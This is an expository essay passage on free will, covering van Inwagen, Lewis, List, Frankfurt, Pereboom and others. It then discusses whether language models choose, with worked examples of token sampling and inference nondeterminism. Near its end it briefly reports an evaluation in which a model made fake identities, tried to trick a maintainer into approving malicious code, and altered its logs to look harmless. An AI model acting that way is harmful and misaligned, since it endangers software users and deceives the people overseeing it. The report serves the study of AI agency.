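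In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in Beta. Suppose I could have tossed a fair coin but left it in my pocket. The coin did not land heads, and I had no choice about that, because I could not have made it land heads. For the same reason, I had no choice about its not landing tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that I had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But I did have a choice about that, because I could have tossed it.

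Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition of N. Np now means roughly that p would definitely still have been true whatever anyone had done, out of all the things they were able to do. "The coin did not land heads" fails this test, since a toss might have produced heads, so the counterexample no longer works. The new definition makes Beta valid, and steps 4 and 6 still look plausible. A compatibilist who thinks the committee member could have voted no therefore has to reject one of those steps. Cyr and Gilley (2025) explain in *No Easy Compatibilism* that some compatibilists say the past would have been different if she had voted no, and others say the laws would have been.

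### Lewis and the bent spoon

In a 1981 paper, Lewis imagined that he had kept his hand on his desk, that determinism was true, and that he could still have raised his hand. He accepted that if he had raised it, some law of nature would have been broken. Uzquiano, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, quotes the passage in which an imaginary opponent takes this as a claim to be able to break the laws of nature and asks whether Lewis can also bend spoons.

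Lewis answered by distinguishing two claims:

- **Weak:** if I had done a certain thing that I can do, some law would have been broken.
- **Strong:** I am able to break a law.

He accepted only the weak claim. If he had raised his hand, something in his brain would first have departed slightly from the actual laws, and his hand would then have gone up in the normal way. Raising his hand would not have been that departure or caused it. He did not claim that he could throw a stone faster than light, because the throw itself would cause something contrary to law.

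In *Lewis on what we can do*, Pruss (2010) explicitly states the principle that Lewis was rejecting: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. In *Arguing about Free Will*, Šuster points out that in the weak sense of having a choice, the laws are not unavoidable, so step 6 of the consequence argument is false. In the strong sense, the premises are true but Beta is invalid.

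Lewis showed that compatibilists need not claim magical powers, but he still had to explain why he was *able* to raise his hand. A prisoner in a locked cell could have walked out if the lock had miraculously failed a moment earlier, but we don't conclude that he was able to leave. The obvious difference is that the prisoner would have failed if he had tried to leave, while Lewis would have succeeded if he had tried to raise his hand.

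This explanation is close to Hobbes's "I can do if I will". Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, argues that Lewis needs something like it for another reason too. Lewis thought that laws are only the best summary of everything that happens, and she thinks this leaves him unable to rule out that we can perform miracles. She suggests repairing his position with a broadly conditional account of abilities, which explains what people can do by what they would do in certain conditions.

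Incompatibilists usually reject accounts of this kind, and so do some compatibilists. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, considers someone so obsessed that he could never even try to do anything else. Perhaps he would succeed if he tried, but we would not say that he can do otherwise. A general skill is not enough either. A pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata perfectly may freeze at an audition, and at that moment she cannot play it any better.

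### A future that is open at one level

List wants to defend a stronger sense in which the committee member could have voted no, even if determinism is true. In his view, what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world.

The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, can serve as an example. Let x be the complete physical state of a person and their surroundings, and let each step be one morning. Suppose psychology can describe only what the person drinks, which is tea if x is below 0.5 and coffee otherwise. Here are two possible histories:

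| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 0.2 (tea) | 0.4 (tea) | 0.8 (coffee) |
| Second history | 0.3 (tea) | 0.6 (coffee) | 0.2 (tea) |

At the physical level there is no choice to make, because 0.2 always leads to 0.4 and 0.3 always leads to 0.6. At the psychological level, both histories have tea on Monday but differ on Tuesday, so Tuesday's drink is still open after Monday's tea. It would remain open even with a longer record, because each new entry halves the range of possible starting numbers, but half of the remaining range still leads to tea the next morning and half to coffee.

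List calls an action agentially possible if the laws of physics allow a history that includes it and that, before the action, matches the actual history in every respect a theory of agents describes. By this definition, the person who started at 0.2 could have had coffee on Tuesday.

List gives two reasons for using this kind of possibility in discussions of free will. First, economists and political scientists explain what people do by assuming that they choose among several options, and nobody has a better explanation. Second, this is what we ordinarily mean by "could". A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise is asking about the murderer's capacities, not about what was possible given the position of every atom in his body. List accepts that his view would be threatened if psychology itself were deterministic, so that someone's thoughts and circumstances always led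 to one action. He thinks this is unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the differences in how people behave.

Critics reply that the choice seems open only because details are left out. Cyr and Gilley compare it to a video game in which the player seems to have two ways forward, but the code already determines which one will happen. A player who found this out would conclude that the other way had never been available. Similarly, if the tea drinker learned on Monday that their number was 0.2, they would know they would not have coffee on Tuesday.

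A tossed coin also has this kind of openness, and nobody thinks a coin has free will. If we pick the starting number at random, the record of teas and coffees has the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses.

In his interview with Carroll, List argued that if the best scientific account of coin tosses uses probabilities, then chance is as real at that level as anything that particle physics describes, and not just a matter of our ignorance. But having more than one possible outcome is not enough for free will. A coin has no goals, and no intention controls how it lands. *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2014) likewise distinguishes a choice that someone endorses from one that is just "indeterministically picked". List's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when the Church told him to withdraw his criticisms. On List's view, Luther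 could have withdrawn them, but standing by them was the only option he could endorse.

This explains why a coin isn't free, but it doesn't answer the consequence argument. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List's definition assumes what he needs to show, because it lets only the psychological past limit what an agent can do. Birch rebuilds the argument with a rule that an agent can do something only if the physical past and laws allow it too. He adds the premise that nobody can change how psychological facts depend on physical ones, and concludes that the agent could not have done otherwise. Birch admits that a compatibilist can reject his rule.

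The tea drinker shows the difficulty with rejecting it, because they would have needed a different number on Monday to have coffee on Tuesday. Cyr and Gilley therefore think List is giving up the fixed past or the fixed laws, as earlier compatibilists did, but without saying so. I think they are right. List may still be right about what judges mean by "could", but we would then have to ask whether that is enough to justify blame.

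### Frankfurt's man with no alternatives

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be to blame for what they did even if they could not have done anything else. In a common version of his example, Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and secretly puts a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of deciding not to kill Smith, the device will make him decide to do it. But Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and the device never operates. Jones could not have done anything else, yet he seems as much to blame as he would be without the device.

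If Frankfurt is right, compatibilists can accept the whole consequence argument. The committee member may still be responsible for voting yes even though she could not have voted no.

The most important objection concerns the sign Black is watching for. Suppose Jones blushes shortly before he would decide to kill Smith, and the device will act if he doesn't blush. Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each argued that Frankfurt's supporters face a dilemma. If the blush guarantees the decision, earlier events determined what Jones did, and an incompatibilist will deny that he was responsible. If the blush does not guarantee it, Jones could still have changed his mind afterwards, so he had an alternative.

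Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher and himself an incompatibilist, designed a case to avoid this dilemma. Joe is thinking of cheating on his taxes. He could decide not to cheat only if he first paid more attention to the moral reasons against it. He can pay more attention whenever he likes, but that would not guarantee that he decided to be honest. A device in his brain will make him cheat if he pays that much attention. He doesn't pay that much attention, so the device never acts, and he cheats. Although nothing determined his decision, he could not have avoided cheating.

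Joe's only alternative was to think harder about morality. Pereboom argues that this doesn't explain why Joe is to blame, since a man who thinks harder may still cheat. Critics answer that thinking harder was the first step towards honesty, and that we blame Joe because he didn't take it. This objection has some force, but it seems odd for Joe's guilt for cheating to depend on a step that, because of the device, could only have led to cheating.

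### Freedom as responding to reasons

Compatibilists who think responsibility doesn't require alternatives need to say what it does require. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most detailed answer in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They begin with a learner driver, Sally, whose instructor has a second set of controls. Sally steers to the right. If she had tried to go left, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. She couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she did guide it to the right. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and they think it is the only kind of control that responsibility requires.

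A person has guidance control of an action if it comes from a process of deliberation that meets two conditions. First, the process must be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza think this happens when people come to see themselves, usually while growing up, as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. Second, the process must respond to reasons, which we can test by imagining the same process in different circumstances. For example, an ordinary thief would leave a wallet alone if a police officer were watching, but a kleptomaniac might take it anyway.

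This test works for Frankfurt's example too. Jones killed Smith through his ordinary deliberation, so we leave out the device and imagine him deliberating in the same way with different reasons. If he would have spared Smith had he known the police were outside, he was responding to reasons.

Responsiveness has two parts. A process is *receptive* if it lets the person recognise reasons, and *reactive* if it leads the person to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to follow a pattern that others can understand and to include some moral reasons. This explains why we excuse the child under seven in Bramhall's example, which Hobbes's definition of liberty could not explain. They require much less reactivity. The same process need only lead the person to act differently in some possible situation because of a good reason to do so.

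The American philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that Fischer and Ravizza require too little reactivity. His example is a man with agoraphobia so severe that he has not left his house for ten years and will not go next door for his daughter's wedding. He would run outside if the house were on fire, so he counts as reactive, but it seems wrong to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could require more reactivity, but they would then have to say how much, and requiring too much would also excuse ordinary weak-willed people.

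None of this requires indeterminism. Whether a person would act differently in other circumstances depends on how their mind works, and a mind can work that way in a deterministic world. This is considerably more freedom than Hobbes's river has, but it does not yet answer Kant, who would have asked where the person's way of responding to reasons came from.

### Designed to choose

Kant's question becomes harder to dismiss if we suppose that somebody designed the person. Pereboom presents four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum acts on his own desires, which fit his character, and he would have held back if the reasons had been sufficiently different. The cases differ in how he came to reason as he did:

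1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he considers whether to kill White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, as it often is anyway.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and this leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
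4. Nobody manipulated Plum. He grew up normally in a deterministic world.

In every case, the events described and the laws of nature guarantee the murder. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is important enough to change that. He concludes that Plum isn't to blame in the fourth case either, and everyone is in that situation if determinism is true.

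Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), involves only one act of design. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state and all the laws of her deterministic universe, and works out that if she creates a particular zygote, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up normally, thinks carefully about what to do, and does as Diana planned. If Ernie is not responsible, and if he does not differ in any relevant way from a person whose zygote formed naturally in a deterministic universe, then that person is not responsible either. Mele does not claim to know that Ernie is not responsible.

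Some compatibilists look for an important difference between the designed person and the ordinary one. Philosophers call this the soft-line reply. It is most plausible against Pereboom's first case, where neuroscientists interfere just before Plum reasons, because one can argue that the reasoning isn't really his own. It is much less plausible for Ernie, because nobody interferes with him after the single-cell stage.

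Philosophers who give the hard-line reply accept that there is no important difference and hold that the designed person is responsible. The American philosopher Michael McKenna recommends working through Pereboom's cases in the opposite order, starting with the ordinary Plum. He is not obviously blameless, so if the other cases don't differ from his in any way that matters, the manipulated Plum is not obviously blameless either. Diana may also deserve blame, just as a man who hires a killer is guilty along with the killer.

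The hard-line reply is more consistent. Compatibilists believe that a person can be responsible even though the remote past guaranteed what they did, and Diana is just another part of Ernie's past. If lightning had produced exactly the same zygote, his life would have gone the same way. But many people feel strongly that a man who does what a goddess designed him to do doesn't deserve to suffer for it. A compatibilist has to say that this feeling is mistaken and arises because we are thinking about Diana's plan instead of how Ernie made his decision.

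### The sceptics

The British philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that nobody could be fully responsible for anything, whether determinism is true or false. His argument, which he set out in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), is roughly as follows:

1. People do what they do because of the way they are.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for the way they are, at least in some mental respects.
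3. To be responsible for that, they must have chosen to be that way.
4. But they would have made that choice because of the way they already were, and they would have to be responsible for that too.
5. This goes back without end, so true responsibility is impossible.

Chance doesn't help, because nobody is responsible for changes in their character that happen by luck.

Most critics reject the second step. A violinist deserves praise for a fine performance although she did not create her own musical talent, and it is not clear why blame should be different. Strawson can answer that he means an unusually strong kind of responsibility, the kind that would make it just to reward some people in heaven and torment others forever in hell. His argument against this kind of responsibility is very good. But most people who blame a thief are not claiming that he deserves eternal torment, and Strawson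 would need a further argument to show that the thief does not deserve a fine.

Pereboom's scepticism is more limited. He thinks nobody would deserve blame if determinism were true, or if choices were a matter of chance, for much the same reason that van Inwagen's replays of Alice's decision looked like luck. He accepts that a self-moving agent of the kind Clarke and Reid believed in could be responsible, but he sees no evidence in physics that such agents exist. He would keep some kinds of blame, such as asking wrongdoers to recognise what they did and change, because these do not depend on anyone deserving to suffer.

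Pereboom compares locking up dangerous criminals to quarantining people with an infectious disease. We may confine a carrier who has done nothing wrong, but only for as long as necessary, and we should make the confinement as comfortable as we can. This would lead to more humane prisons. But we also quarantine people before they have infected anyone, so the comparison could justify detaining someone who is dangerous but has committed no crime. Pereboom replies that we should be very reluctant to take away anyone's liberty, especially since we often predict violence wrongly. That is a sensible practical limit, though someone who believes people can deserve punishment can object more simply that an innocent person doesn't deserve prison.

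The American biologist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion from science in *Determined* (2023). He traces an action's causes back through neural activity a second before, hormones in the previous hours, stress in recent months, then adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes, and the culture of the person's ancestors. To prove that free will exists, he says, someone would have to find a neuron that caused the behaviour and show that nothing in this history influenced its firing.

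Compatibilists don't claim that any such neuron exists. In his paper on AI, List calls control over one's entire causal history an unrealistic demand, and says that judges don't require it when deciding whether someone is responsible. Sapolsky's biology shows that our choices have causes, which Hume would have accepted, but it cannot settle the disputed question of whether having causes makes a choice unfree.

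Sapolsky has a better argument from history. People once blamed epileptics for their seizures, and twentieth-century psychiatrists blamed mothers for their children's schizophrenia. When scientists found biological causes, the blame came to look cruel. Sapolsky expects the same to happen with the rest of human behaviour. These examples are a good reason to be cautious about blame. But a seizure does not respond to reasons, and the mothers had not caused the illness. It doesn't follow that we would excuse a careful embezzler if we understood his brain equally well.

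### A biological case for freedom

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, defends free will from biology in *Free Agents*, published in the same year as *Determined*. He begins with very simple organisms such as bacteria, which can swim towards food by checking whether its concentration is higher than it was a moment ago. A bacterium uses information about its surroundings to keep itself alive, whereas a stone just rolls wherever forces push it. Evolution then produced animals that can remember, compare possible actions, plan over longer periods and, in our case, think about their own reasons.

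In Mitchell's view, patterns of brain activity matter because of what they mean to the animal, such as "food" or "danger". The details of individual neurons often make no difference, because the cells downstream respond to the overall pattern. List and Menzies give a similar reason for saying that the committee member's intention made the difference to her vote.

Unlike them, Mitchell also relies on indeterminism. He thinks a brain's physical state at one moment does not settle its next state, because there is randomness at the lowest level and neurons are noisy. The organisation of the whole animal can then settle what happens. Randomness can also be useful. A prey animal that always fled in the same direction would be easy to catch, and a person with a problem may need some unexpected ideas before choosing a good one.

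Mitchell gives a convincing account of how animals came to act for reasons of their own, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks a brain is too mechanical for this. But he may not need the randomness. A choice settled by chance faces the luck objection, as Kane's account did, and reasons could settle a choice even in a deterministic world. Chance may help someone think of more options, but a program can get the same help by drawing random numbers. Noise in neurons may come from causes that nobody has measured, so it is not strong evidence against determinism.

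Sapolsky and Mitchell agree about much of the biology, including that genes and experience shape a person's character, and neither believes in a soul that acts on the brain from outside. Mitchell thinks people can still control what they do within the limits that genes and experience set, while Sapolsky thinks those limits, and whatever people do within them, are a matter of luck.

### What philosophers believe

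In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers which views they accepted or leaned towards. They invited 7,685 people, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 took part. The table gives their answers on free will beside those from a smaller survey in 2009.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59% | 59% |
| Libertarianism | 14% | 19% |
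| No free will | 12% | 11% |
| Other answers | 15% | 11% |

About 78% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey chose one of the two views usually associated with belief in free will, which is evidence against the claim that educated people no longer believe in it. The figures also show that compatibilism is not an eccentric position. But fewer than a quarter of those invited replied, and most respondents do not specialise in free will. The 2009 survey also covered a different group, so the increase in libertarianism may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

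The survey also groups together people who disagree. List and Fischer both count as compatibilists, though List thinks free will requires alternatives and Fischer thinks responsibility does not. Someone who answered "no free will" may have meant only that nobody deserves to suffer, which many people would consider a different claim.

People outside philosophy may see the question differently. List (2023) reports in *Agential possibilities* that in several studies many of them thought determinism conflicts with making real choices, though he does not regard the evidence as conclusive. Such studies can help settle what people ordinarily mean by free will, which is relevant to whether compatibilists mean something else by the term. Neither these studies nor a vote among philosophers can show whether Beta is valid or whether Ernie deserves blame.

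## Is an AI system's behaviour fixed by its program?

Even people who think determinism is compatible with human freedom may deny that a computer can be free, because it follows a program that somebody else supplied.

### Lovelace and Turing on originality

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this idea in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant that it could not discover a truth unless someone had first given it a method. But she suggested in the same notes that people could still learn something new from the engine, by inventing formulas for it to work out and so getting numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of looking for.

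*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes how Lovelace's remark entered the dispute about electronic computers a century later. In 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that these machines do only what their operators tell them to. In a 1949 book, he quoted Lovelace in support. But Hartree also thought it might be possible to build equipment that would think for itself, and Turing agreed with him that Lovelace's remark did not rule this out.

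Turing replied to Lovelace at more length in his 1951 talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He thought she had described very well how people actually used computers. Mathematicians planned the whole calculation in advance and wanted as few surprises as possible. Turing agreed that a computer does only what we order it to do, unless it breaks down, but he argued that we can give an order without knowing what it will lead to, just as someone can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. He therefore rejected the stronger claim, which Lovelace's remark can seem to imply, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, and that the originality did not lie entirely with the programmer.

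Turing was clearly right that we can give orders without knowing their consequences. In 1950 he described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its answer to a new number.

It is less clear that a surprising machine has originated anything, because surprise depends on the observer. Turing said that machines often surprised him, but admitted that this was largely because he calculated hurriedly and carelessly, and a user's mistake does not make a machine original. His comparison with teaching is a better argument. We do not credit a teacher with everything a pupil discovers, and Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. If a person who had teachers can be original, having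 a programmer does not by itself show that a machine cannot be.

### Turing's dilemma

A program's results can surprise everyone even if it could not have produced any others. In the same talk, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined". He saw two ways to resolve this conflict. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, in which case the machine lacks nothing that we have. Or we may really have free will, although nothing in our behaviour shows it, and then even a perfect imitation of a person would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

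Turing did not mention the compatibilist answer. Hobbes would have said that being determined does not prevent a person or a computer from being free, but he would still have asked whether the computer had any desires.

Turing said that a machine that imitates a brain must *appear* to have free will, whichever way out is correct. His roulette wheel or supply of radium would help, but he thought neither was necessary, because a deterministic machine, such as his example using the digits of π, can look just as random. A year earlier, he had discussed computers with instructions such as "throw the die and put the resulting number into store 1000". He noted that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself".

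Turing thought chance was useful. Suppose we want a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. We could try 51, then 52, and so on until we reached 81, or we could try numbers at random. He thought the random method was probably better for a machine that was learning how to behave, since there would be many satisfactory solutions and it would only need to find one.

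Some readers think Turing nevertheless believed that free will requires indeterminism, and Proudfoot lists Aaronson and Lloyd among them. The best evidence for this reading is "Nature of Spirit", a short essay that Turing wrote when he was young and did not publish. In it, he says that modern physics has overthrown the theory that our actions are predestined, and that we have a will that can determine what atoms do in some part of the brain, with the rest of the body amplifying the effect. This is close to the view of Eddington, whose book Turing had borrowed from his school library several times in 1929 and 1930. Aaronson points out that Turing was still mentioning Eddington in 1951, but Turing mentioned him then only as someone who doubted that anyone could predict a brain.

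Proudfoot replies that Turing's later work makes no serious use of spirits or uncaused events. Turing would not call the dice-throwing machine free, and he thought a machine that merely looked random would serve just as well. She takes this to support her view that, for Turing, free will depends partly on how we respond to an agent.

She compares this to colour. Roughly, an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, even though its particles have no colour. In the same way, an agent would have free will if it appeared free to the right observers in the right conditions. For a learning machine, the right observer would be a teacher who trains it without knowing how it works inside. This helps with the worry that people would lose their free will if a scientist worked out how their brains work, because the scientist would no longer be the right kind of observer. But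 it is hard to see why knowing less about an agent should make someone a better judge of whether it is free.

Proudfoot's reading explains Turing's 1950 refusal better than the indeterminist reading does, but it does not fit his second way out. There he said that people might really have free will even though nothing in their behaviour revealed it, which would be impossible if having free will were a matter of appearing to have it. Turing may not have had a settled theory. Proudfoot notes that he never explicitly said whether people have free will.

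### How a language model produces text

Turing estimated in 1950 that about sixty people, writing code for fifty years, might produce a program good enough for his imitation game, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He proposed instead building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

Language models are closer to the child machine. Engineers write the code that specifies the arithmetic, but training sets the weights, the many numbers that the arithmetic uses. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes the basic method. The network receives a human-written passage and gives probabilities for what comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable, and moves on to the next piece of the real text, whatever the network predicted. Many developers add a later stage, in which the model writes its own answers and the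 procedure adjusts the weights to favour those that score well.

Nobody has written down what the model should say about baking, for example, and a developer could not find out by reading the code. But the weights normally stay the same after training. If the arithmetic were exact, the same weights and text would always give the same scores, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

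*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper about randomness in language models, uses the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". Suppose that only three tokens could come next, and that their scores are 2 for "eggs", 1 for "butter" and 0 for "milk". A formula called softmax turns each score s into a probability:

p = e^(s/T) / (the sum of e^(s/T) for all the tokens)

Here e is about 2.718, and T is the temperature, a setting the developer or user chooses. At temperature 1, the numerator is 7.39 for "eggs", 2.72 for "butter" and 1 for "milk". Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the probabilities. Temperature 0.5 doubles every score before the same calculation, which raises the leading token's probability.

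| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eggs | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| butter | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| milk | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The computer then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 gives "eggs", a number between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "butter", and anything higher gives "milk". A draw of 0.7 would give "butter" at temperature 1 but "eggs" at temperature 0.5. The computer adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, so a single unlikely draw can change everything that follows. Some systems first exclude unlikely tokens. If this one kept only the two most likely tokens, "milk" would drop out and the probability of "eggs" would rise to 0.73. At temperature 0, the computer skips the draw and always takes the token with the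 highest score.

The draws are usually not strictly random. They come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers with no obvious pattern. The same seed always gives the same series. *Entropy, Computing and Rationality* (2020) makes the same point about Turing's digits of π. A developer could instead take the numbers from the radioactive decay of radium, and nobody could tell from the text.

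### Why identical requests get different replies

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it should give the same reply every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test with a large model from the Qwen3 family. The researchers asked it 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, always at temperature 0, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

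The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A model's scores come from very long sums. To save time, a server processes requests from several people in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the server splits up the sums and the order in which it adds the numbers. Someone who sends the same request twice can therefore get slightly different scores, depending on how many other people are using the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names changes in batch size as the largest source of the variation.

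A tiny difference can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. They ran models on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most probable token. With the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use, one model's accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, its accuracy on those problems did not vary.

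Thinking Machines Lab argues that replies to the same prompt vary mainly because the order in which the computer adds numbers changes with the size of the batch of requests. Engineers have often blamed the fact that a processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. The Lab quotes an explanation of this kind from Yuan and colleagues, and objects that a server that receives exactly the same batch of requests will produce exactly the same replies. When the Lab's researchers made the computer add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. This method is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

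So the program and the prompt don't always fix the reply, even at temperature 0. The server's other work can also affect it, much as a ringing phone could have stopped Ted from going to the fridge. But the other users' requests that changed the batch did not give the model any freedom to say "New York City", because the model had no information about those requests and no control over their effect on its scores. Different replies to the same question are therefore poor evidence that a model is choosing between them.

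A conversation also depends on what people type, which the program doesn't fix. At most, the program fixes how the model would respond to each possible input. The same is true of a pocket calculator, so this dependence on input does not make a model free either.

### Is sampling a kind of choice?

A random draw makes a model's output harder to predict, but Keshet argues that it doesn't make the model the author of what it produces, because the model neither weighs the alternatives nor commits itself to one. He says the same about "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps and may generate several answers and keep the most frequent. He regards this as further statistical selection, not deliberation.

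A random draw is not a choice. *Free Will and Physics* imagines a fairground automaton that takes a coin, pours a cup of tea, and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. If dice in the machinery settled whether it drank, its behaviour would be harder to predict, but the automaton would have no more control over it.

A model that samples may still make choices, because the random draw comes only after a long calculation has scored the options. A chess program might rate every legal move and then pick at random from the best three. Which of the three it plays is a matter of chance, but it avoids giving away its queen because it rates such moves poorly. If the program chooses anything, it does so when it rates the moves.

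How much a draw matters also depends on the probabilities. If a model gives a probability of 0.999 to refusing a dangerous request, it will nearly always refuse, whatever the seed. If it gives approving and rejecting a loan a probability of 0.5 each, the applicant's result is a matter of luck, as Alice's honesty seemed to be in van Inwagen's replays. At temperature 0 there is no draw, so if a model still makes no choices at that setting, sampling cannot be the reason. Keshet would reach the same conclusion about a model that never sampled, because his main argument is about meaning and commitment.

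Compatibilists agree with Keshet that randomness adds no freedom. *Free Will and Physics* cites Dennett's argument that random decision-making is contrary to free will. But compatibilists also think that removing randomness takes no freedom away, so if a computer system could ever be free, it would be just as free when it ran from a known seed. Keshet says his account is compatible with this, since he thinks free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism. He therefore cannot argue, and does not argue, that a model is unfree merely because its program and seed determine what it says.

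The source of a model's random numbers matters to incompatibilists. They must say that a model whose random numbers come from a seed cannot be free, however well it reasons, because its program, its inputs and the seed determine every token. This objection would no longer apply if the numbers came from radioactive decay, and if decay really is undetermined, although the model would calculate its scores exactly as before. Even then, few libertarians would call the model free. Kane, for example, wanted the uncertainty to come from a conflict in the agent's own will, and radioactive decay in a separate device is not such a conflict. He would have to ask whether the model has a will at all, which does not depend on where its random numbers come from.

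## Can a computed system be an agent?

In debates about free will, an agent is something that acts for goals of its own and is not merely moved. AI engineers usually mean less by the word. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as things that act, observe the effects, and use this feedback to adapt what they do. Engineers turn a language model into such an agent by adding a "harness", ordinary computer code that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes (a web search, for example) and gives it the results as new text. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that the AI field's conditions for agency are much looser than those we apply to people. A system can therefore be an agent in the engineers' sense while philosophers still dispute whether it has goals of its own.

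### "It is only an algorithm"

Many people think a computer clearly cannot be an agent, because it only carries out an algorithm. Rehak (2025) argues for a version of this view in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. He regards AI systems as complex tools that behave deterministically and whose "intentions" are set by people from outside. If a system such as ChatGPT doesn't behave deterministically, he attributes this to randomness that its developers deliberately built in. He thinks real agency would require an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative outcome and a moment of conscious decision.

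Saying that a computer is "only an algorithm" doesn't prove that it has no goals, because the remark describes the system's parts, and an agent can have parts that are not agents. We can describe people the same way. List quotes a passage in which Dennett describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless "micro-robot", with no extra ingredient. If the remark about algorithms proved that computers have no goals, "it is only neurons" would prove that people have none either. Anyone who uses the remark against computers therefore has to name something that neurons provide and algorithms don't.

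Rehak does name some candidates for what is missing, but the outside origin of a system's goals is not a convincing one. Evolution and upbringing gave people many of their aims, and an employee who gets a task from a manager still acts to complete it. Other critics of AI agency have developed more careful proposals. Some think the missing element is meaning, and others think it is a living body.

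### Agency as the best explanation

List thinks that some AI systems probably are agents. He defines an intentional agent as something that acts in a goal-directed way because of its beliefs and desires. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how they should be, or a ranking of the possibilities. List assumes, as Dennett does in his chess computer example, that a system can be explained by its goals even if it also has a complete mechanical description.

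Dennett defines an agent as anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent. List worries that this makes agency depend on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Evidence can mislead, so on his view we could be wrong about whether something is an agent.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a case where this kind of explanation seems hard to avoid. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber-security abilities of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. The model researched the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look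 harmless. These steps make sense together if the model was trying to get the code approved. The probabilities it gave to each word would not explain why it needed a fake identity. But the testers had given the model its overall goal, and it may have learned the pattern from human accounts of hacking.

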